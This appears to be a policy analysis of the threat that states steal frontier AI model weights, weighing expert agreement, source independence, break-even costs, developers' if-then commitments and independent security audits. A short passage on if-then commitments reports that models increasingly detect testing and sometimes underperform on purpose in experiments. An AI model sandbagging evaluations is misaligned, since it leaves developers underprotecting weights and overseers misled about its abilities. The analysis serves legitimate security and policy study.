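RAND's researchers and the National Security Agency (NSA) both consider model weights a target, according to a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). The paper quotes the NSA's concern about "foreign adversaries' interest in targeting U.S. AI models". For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important work in the field. Even Banerjee, who doubts that the weights would be worth much to most thieves, expects some governments to want them. The public evidence, such as the distillation campaigns, is mostly about motive, and an intelligence agency may well have better evidence.

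*Present security would not stop the most capable states.* In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart says that frontier developers are not protected against a state that makes them a priority target. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the summary of another talk, puts most developers at level 2 or 3 on RAND's security scale and estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development. In July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable of about 50 experts, where participants compared security at many AI companies to that of universities or startups.

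Anthropic's own rules support the same conclusion. The security standard it applied to its strongest models in 2025 did not require it to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This is better evidence than an outsider's opinion because Anthropic knows its own defences and had little reason to understate them.

Meserole, who heads an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, comes closest to offering a contrasting view. He told Congress that established security practices provide a good foundation for protecting frontier AI, but he did not claim that they would stop a top-priority operation by a major state. His testimony has a section on distillation and none on weight theft, which may mean that the body's members consider distillation more urgent or that they prefer to discuss it.

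The main support for the claim that a theft is likely by a given date is the agreement of 21 people at one workshop. RAND scored how likely an attack is to succeed, not when someone will attempt it, and Bengio and colleagues give no date.

Experts disagree most about whether a theft would be catastrophic. The summary of the talk on securing weights warns of catastrophic misuse, and Ro Khanna has warned of a danger to all humanity. Participants in the Federation's roundtable were more restrained. Several called theft a strategic and geopolitical risk, and many argued that a stolen model could give a state or another group meaningful help even if a rival's own models were nearly as good.

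Other writers see reasons to expect less harm. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give people time to prepare for a dangerous open model. He worries more about people misusing AI for hacking or biological attacks than about an open model taking over. His argument is weaker for a theft that stays secret. The lead may also be smaller than he thinks, which would reduce what a thief gains by stealing a released model. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the open model GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks by itself, although UK AISI's hacking tests put it level with older Claude models.

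On the IPCC's scales, the four claims might score as follows. The labels are a judgement and not the result of a vote.

| Claim | Agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are a target | High | Medium: official warnings and signs of motive |
| Present security would not stop the most capable states | High | Medium: expert scores and one developer's own standard, but few public tests |
| A state will probably steal frontier weights before 2030 | Medium, among very few people | Limited: one small poll and a scenario |
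| The result would be catastrophic | Low | Limited: analogy, model tests and inference |

A sentence such as "experts agree that weight theft is a catastrophic risk" wrongly implies that the last claim has the same high agreement as the first two.

### How many independent opinions are there?

Several of these sources draw on RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The table lists the sources that discuss how well developers could resist a theft, and what each draws on.

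| Source | What it draws on |
|---|---|
| Rodriguez and Harris | An interview with Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's report |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Interviews and a workshop; two of its authors, Nevo and Dan Lahav, also wrote RAND's report |
| Dean | RAND's attacker classes and an adapted version of its levels, plus workshop polls |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | RAND's security levels |
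| Federation of American Scientists | A roundtable, and a paper on weights that relies heavily on RAND |
| Thiergart's talk | The theft of chip secrets from Google, among other things |
| Anthropic's 2025 standard | The company's knowledge of its own security |

The interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a convenient introduction to RAND's findings, but it can't confirm them. The organisers of the Federation's roundtable gave participants the paper on weights before the meeting, so some of the 50 experts may have been repeating what they had just read. Even the Manifold market has a link to RAND, since one of the automated accounts cited Dean's forecast as a reason to bet against a theft in 2026.

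Five of the seven sources in the table are closely connected to RAND's report, so if RAND's experts misjudged how hard it is to reach a well-protected weight store, most of these sources could repeat the mistake. They may still be right, since RAND's experts included security staff at frontier companies, and a source can use RAND's scale without adopting its conclusions. Dean, for example, collected new opinions.

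A standard formula shows how quickly shared information reduces the value of a crowd. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is only as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 27 experts and a correlation of 0.1, that is 7.5 experts. With a correlation of 0.5, it is fewer than two. Nobody has measured ρ for opinions about weight theft, but among people who read the same report and attend the same workshops it is unlikely to be close to zero.

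The major reports also share contributors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists model theft among the risks that auditors should examine, and ten of its 48 authors also wrote for or advised the *International AI Safety Report*. Lahav reviewed that report informally, as did Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Reviewers don't necessarily endorse what they review, and Brundage and colleagues state that even authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Bengio and colleagues include a similar disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report*, so readers can't assume that all of its "over 100 experts" endorse any particular sentence.

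Financial interests can also bias several sources in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported both the Federation's roundtable and the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, and one of its staff wrote the paper on weights. Lahav and two co-authors on *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that the paper's recommendations could expand their market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. These interests don't justify dismissing the work, but they would all tend to make the threat look larger.

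The most independent evidence comes from people with information that RAND didn't have. Anthropic's standard and the NSA's warning are examples, though outsiders can't check what the NSA knows. The security assessments described by the Financial Times would also count if someone verified the report.

### A worked rating

Suppose an official in early December 2026 has to rate one event: a rival state secretly copies a leading American developer's most capable model, released or not. "Severity" here means how bad the reasonable worst case would be, on the British register's scale of 1 to 5.

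| What she rates | Claim | Rating | Kind of evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Misuse of the copy causes billions of pounds of damage | 4, with a range of 3 to 5 | Analogy with NotPetya; tests of models without safeguards; developers' judgement | Up: a trial in which current models greatly help skilled people with biological weapons. Down: an equally capable open model |
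| Horizon: feasibility | The most capable states could do it | Already | Expert scores; Anthropic's standard | A realistic test in which state-level attackers fail |
| Horizon: theft | A state does it before 2030 | About as likely as not, with low confidence | One small poll; signs of motive | A documented attempt; a larger and more varied survey |
| Horizon: disclosure | The public learns of it within a year | Less likely than not | Analogy with other espionage; the thief's and victim's motives | Laws that make developers report thefts publicly |
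| Horizon: harm | Someone uses the copy for a large cyberattack | Possible within months of the theft; no date for anything worse | Inference from what the model can do | Tests of unreleased models; evidence of how long a thief needs to prepare |
| Agreement on security | Present defences would not stop the most capable states | High, on medium evidence | Expert statements, many of them linked to RAND | Assessments by people who don't rely on RAND's work |
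| Agreement on outcome | The theft would be catastrophic | Low, on limited evidence | Conflicting arguments | A survey that defines "catastrophic" and specifies the model |

Her most debatable choice is to rate a theft before 2030 "about as likely as not"; another official could reasonably choose "likely". Most participants in the workshop poll would have put the chance higher. Her estimate is somewhat lower than theirs because they were probably more worried than other specialists, but not much lower, because the public record would show no theft even if one had happened in secret.

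She rates severity at 4 because NotPetya's worldwide damage would score 4, and its makers used tools much less versatile than a frontier model. A 5 is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker, so she gives a range.

If a frontier model's stolen weights appeared online tomorrow, we would know that a theft had happened and that the public had learned of it. We would also conclude that harm could happen sooner, because many more people could use the model. But we would have no new reason to think that experts agreed about a catastrophe until someone had tested what the model could do.

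## When is it reasonable to act before a confirmed case?

Acting before a confirmed case is reasonable when a measure costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Cheap steps, such as testing a developer's security and recording the results, easily meet that condition. Protection against the most capable states costs far more, and whether it is worth the money depends mainly on how much damage a theft would do, the figure experts know least about. Waiting for a publicly confirmed theft is a poor alternative because several could happen before the public heard of one.

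### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. A government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that achieve nothing or make matters worse. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. The report does not recommend policies.

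A weight security rule adopted before a confirmed theft could become outdated. Suppose a government had required developers in 2024 to cap outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day. If Brown and colleagues' compression results hold for large models, that cap would now delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by days instead of months. Developers would still have to obey the rule, and some might have stopped looking for better protection.

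Waiting for a confirmed case has its own risks, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, and protection added after a theft helps only later models. Strong protection also takes a long time to build, perhaps five years for RAND's security level 5.

A government that waits for a confirmed case may wait longer than it realises. If each theft has a chance d of becoming public, the average number of thefts up to and including the first public one is 1/d. With d at 30%, that is 3.3 thefts, so the government would have missed two or three, on average, before it started work. If thefts happened once every four years and new defences took five years to build, another 1.25 thefts would happen on average before the defences were ready. At one theft every twenty years, that average would be 0.25. If thefts do happen, public confirmation is therefore a late and unreliable signal, though this calculation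 is not evidence that secret thefts have happened.

### What early action would cost

Stronger security obviously costs money for guarded buildings, special hardware and staff, but lost research time could also be expensive, even though the company never gets a bill for it. Suppose extra checks take half an hour a day from each of 2,000 researchers, and each researcher costs the company $1 million a year. Half an hour is a sixteenth of an eight-hour day, so the company would lose $125 million worth of research time a year.

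A developer that keeps its best model off the market until a secure data centre is ready may also lose ground to its competitors. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious one, and that countries face similar pressure. If a competitor releases an equally capable model from a poorly protected data centre, the developer's delay will have done little for public safety.

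Strict security can make models harder for outsiders to study. Independent researchers already lack the money and computing power to repeat the work of leading companies, which use internal models more capable than any the public can try. Guarding a model's files doesn't prevent outsiders from sending it questions, but a researcher who wants to examine its inner workings would probably have to work on the developer's premises and under its rules.

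A fixed cost also favours large firms. Spending $500 million a year takes 2.5% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and half at one that earns $1 billion. If a law imposed the same standard on both, the smaller company might have to stop building frontier models, which would leave more power with the few companies that could pay.

A government can require a company to guard the weights it has chosen to keep private without stopping anyone else from publishing theirs. Protecting closed weights therefore doesn't conflict with the main concern of some critics of early action, who worry about limits on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues consider open-weight models especially valuable to people with few resources.

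### The argument over evidence-based policy

Most published debate about evidence concerns AI regulation in general, and some of its arguments fit weight theft much better than others. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They warned that major laws could do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't clearly understand the risks.

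*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that such a demand can prevent people from gathering the evidence. It gives several reasons why the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. Many academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or taken their money. The paper points out that five of the seventeen signatories, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had company ties that the 2024 statement did not list. A later version of the statement acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't name them.

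A developer keeps the logs that would reveal a theft of its model's weights, and it has reasons not to publish them. A rule against acting until the public has proof would therefore give the companies it was meant to govern a good deal of influence over when anyone acts.

Their historical comparison with tobacco and fossil fuel companies fits less well. Those companies spent decades calling for more research while they sold a harmful product, and they had little to gain from admitting the harm. An AI developer loses money and a competitive lead if someone steals its model, so it has its own reasons to take the threat seriously. It is more likely to exaggerate how good its defences are than to deny the threat.

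Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a food regulation might ban an ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers work, much as a food regulation might require nutrition labels. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce information. One of the 15 goals they list is for frontier developers to document their security measures, in general terms that don't help an attacker, and they give the difficulty of securing weights as the reason. By their count in February 2025, the EU was the only one of seven jurisdictions that fully required this documentation, and China partly required it. California has since passed its own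 requirement.

Documentation requirements matter because companies have an incentive not to write problems down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a fault creates a document that an opposing lawyer can use. An email warning that too many people can copy a model's weights could be used in the same way. If the law required a written assessment, a company would also take a legal risk by not writing the problem down.

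The distinction between process and substance stops being useful when the rule is itself a security requirement. A requirement to keep weights on isolated hardware governs how a developer works, so it is a process rule by this definition. But Casper and colleagues defend process rules largely because such rules are cheap and have little downside, which is true of a written report but not of a requirement that costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 2024 statement's demand for better evidence is much more persuasive for an expensive rule, especially if a developer would have to rebuild its data centres to comply and couldn't easily undo the work.

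Bommasani has since put more emphasis on producing evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to look for ways to speed up research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction, modelling and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. By that standard, there is already a good deal of evidence about weight theft, including RAND's scores and the staged break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, though it mostly concerns how a theft could happen rather than how often thefts occur.

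Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* also suggests that governments help researchers reach a scientific consensus, including on what is still uncertain. Anyone organising that effort for weight theft would have to include people with no connection to RAND's report, or they would only collect the same opinions again.

The two camps are closer than they seem from the criticism. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

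### When probabilities are too weak for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good personal record. Insurers have past cases of car accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one. Extinction through AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

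Forecasts of extinction from AI differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

A forecaster's record is little help in judging whether they exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, and the second does too, except that they never give a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

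Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A guess is not enough, particularly when the restrictions burden some people much more than others. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

How far this applies to weight theft depends on which step someone is estimating. The theft itself is a kind of espionage, and forecasters can learn from many past cases of espionage and computer intrusion, even if none involves a leading closed model. Forecasts of a theft by a certain date can also be scored within a few years, whereas nobody could ever score a forecast of extinction. Checking forecasters' accuracy would still be slow, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's formula it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts to expose someone who never gave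 a probability below 10%. A secret theft would also make an accurate forecaster look wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies almost fully to any estimate of the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, because no past case is closely comparable. A government that banned open-weight models because of such an estimate would be doing what they warn against.

Their argument has much less force against ordinary security measures, because it concerns public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. A developer doesn't owe the public a justification for protecting its own files better. Good security also protects customers' data and trade secrets, so much of it would be worthwhile even if nobody tried to steal a model.

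*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities, arguing that they make people accountable because others can track who predicts well. That defence works better for thefts than for extinction. A harder problem, raised by a reader commenting on the original essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it, as they claim.

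### A break-even calculation

One way to use uncertain numbers is to ask how large the damage would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. If the measure costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by r, it breaks even when the average theft costs

L = C / r

In an illustrative case, security costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by six percentage points, say from 10% to 4%. The spending is worthwhile if the average theft would cost more than $500 million / 0.06, or about $8.3 billion. If the security cut the chance by only two points, the average theft would have to cost more than $25 billion.

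| Cut in the yearly chance of theft | Break-even loss if security costs $250 million a year | If it costs $500 million | If it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 points | $4.2 billion | $8.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 2 points | $12.5 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| 0.5 points | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |

People who agree on how well security works can still disagree about how much risk it removes, because they may start from different estimates of the chance of theft. Security that stops 60% of thefts would cut a 10% yearly chance by six percentage points, but a 3.3% chance by only two. If the yearly chance was 1%, even perfect security couldn't remove more than one point, and the break-even loss would be at least $50 billion.

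Whether it is reasonable to act usually depends most on the size of the loss, which is by far the least certain input. A developer can get quotes for security measures and will probably know their cost to within a factor of four. Experts might estimate that the measures would cut the chance of theft by anywhere from half a percentage point to ten points, a factor of 20. Estimates of the average loss could differ by a factor of 1,000, from $1 billion if a thief gains little that free models don't offer to $1 trillion if a few thefts end in disaster. Better cost estimates would therefore change few minds, but a convincing study of what stolen models add to a thief's abilities could settle whether to act.

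If 99 thefts in 100 cost $2 billion each, the remaining one must cost about $635 billion to bring the average up to $8.3 billion. Anyone who recommends the $500 million programme on these numbers is relying on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The case for a $50 million measure that lowers the probability of theft by three percentage points doesn't depend on such an estimate, because the measure breaks even at an average loss of $1.7 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost of an ordinary theft.

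Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that an enormous loss can justify almost anything. If a theft would cost $100 trillion on average, the $500 million programme pays for itself even if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by only 1 in 200,000, an effect too small for anyone to measure.

The result also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $3 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Cutting the annual chance of theft by six percentage points saves an expected $720 million a year in total, which is more than the $500 million the security costs. But the developer saves only $180 million of that, so it would lose money by paying for the security itself. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially, and this gap is the best argument for it. A legal requirement could also close the gap, but the developer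 would still have to pay for the security.

Spending on defences is harder to justify when they take years to build. If the developer pays $500 million a year for ten years but the defences work only in the last five, the break-even loss doubles from $8.3 billion to $16.7 billion. Cheap measures that work immediately are therefore the natural place to start. But if a developer expects to need defences in five years, and they take five years to build, it has to begin now.

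### Security tied to what a model can do

Leading developers have avoided part of the dilemma by making their security depend on their models' abilities. In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. For example, it might promise to protect a model's weights against criminal groups if the model could meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons. The company can then act before any theft has occurred, without paying for heavy security around a model that would be of little use to a thief.

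Companies have already acted on such promises. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The best-known commitments are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The table compares their weight security requirements as of December 2025.

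| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can do much of a junior AI researcher's work | A model reaches "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement; at "Critical", development stops until security meets a higher standard | A model reaches a "critical capability level", with alerts set to go off earlier |
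| Attackers covered | Criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders, and states that don't single the company out | No named class; the framework lists security controls instead | Those matching RAND's level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the ability |
| Attackers excluded | State programmes aimed at the company; sophisticated insiders and those working for a state | None named | In effect, the top-priority operations of the most capable states, since no ability calls for level 5 |
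| Outside checks | Independent security testing planned; a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures | Independent security audits among the listed controls | Possible consultation of outside experts; no regular audit promised |

Outsiders can judge a promise to stop criminal groups, such as Anthropic's, more easily than a list of controls that doesn't specify an attacker. Anthropic's promise looks weaker than OpenAI's because Anthropic was the most open about which attackers it did not expect to stop. Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels also makes its plans easier to judge. Google DeepMind recommends the strongest protection for models that could automate AI research, and less for models that could help with weapons or hacking. This fits the argument that a rival state would gain most from a model that speeds up research.

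None of the three promised to stop a major state that made the company a top priority, so even perfect compliance would have left the company exposed to such a state.

Companies also change these documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. According to Semafor, the new version dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that ties its security to a future test can change the promise before the test arrives, and competition gives it a reason to do so when keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage.

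If-then commitments also have a timing problem. A developer can fully test a model only after training it, and by then the weights can already be stolen. Early alerts help if the developer can strengthen its security faster than its models improve. If an alert comes six months before a model becomes dangerous and the new defences take 18 months to build, the weights are underprotected for a year. No test gives the five years' warning needed for level 5 security, so a developer can't wait for a test result before starting work on it.

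The tests can also miss an ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, and that some have performed below their true ability in experiments. If the tests missed an ability, the developer would protect the weights too little while believing it had met its commitment.

### Independent audits of weight security

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer protects its weights as well as it claims. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with the safety frameworks, and they cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

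Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent experts who can see confidential information. The auditors would check a developer's claims about its security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

The proposal defines four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, so an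 auditor can't currently promise, for instance, that a developer hasn't concealed a badly protected copy of its weights.

Auditors could become a security risk, since someone who studies a company's defences learns where they are weak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter version.

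The proposals also include rules to keep auditors honest, because a developer that pays its auditor and can replace it the next year will tend to prefer a lenient one. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around, people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and a non-profit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Audit findings would lapse when conditions changed, as they might if a developer moved its weights to a new data centre. Governments could encourage audits by requiring them from companies that want public contracts.

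The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and standards for top-level red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which sells both auditing and red-teaming, helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the case for testing AI companies' security hardly depends on Irregular's opinion.

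A realistic test, in which a team tries to copy a developer's weights, would provide evidence that the public record can't. Suppose that testers would succeed at 60% of badly protected developers and 10% of well protected ones, and that a developer is equally likely to be either. If one team fails to copy the weights, the chance that they are badly protected falls from 50% to 31%. If three teams working independently all fail, it falls to 8%.

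Even three good tests would show little about an attack by a major state, because a private team doesn't have years to prepare or the power to recruit spies. Governments have people with that experience, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share classified threat information with developers. They could also lend specialists for a test, if the developer were willing to let a government try to take its most valuable files.
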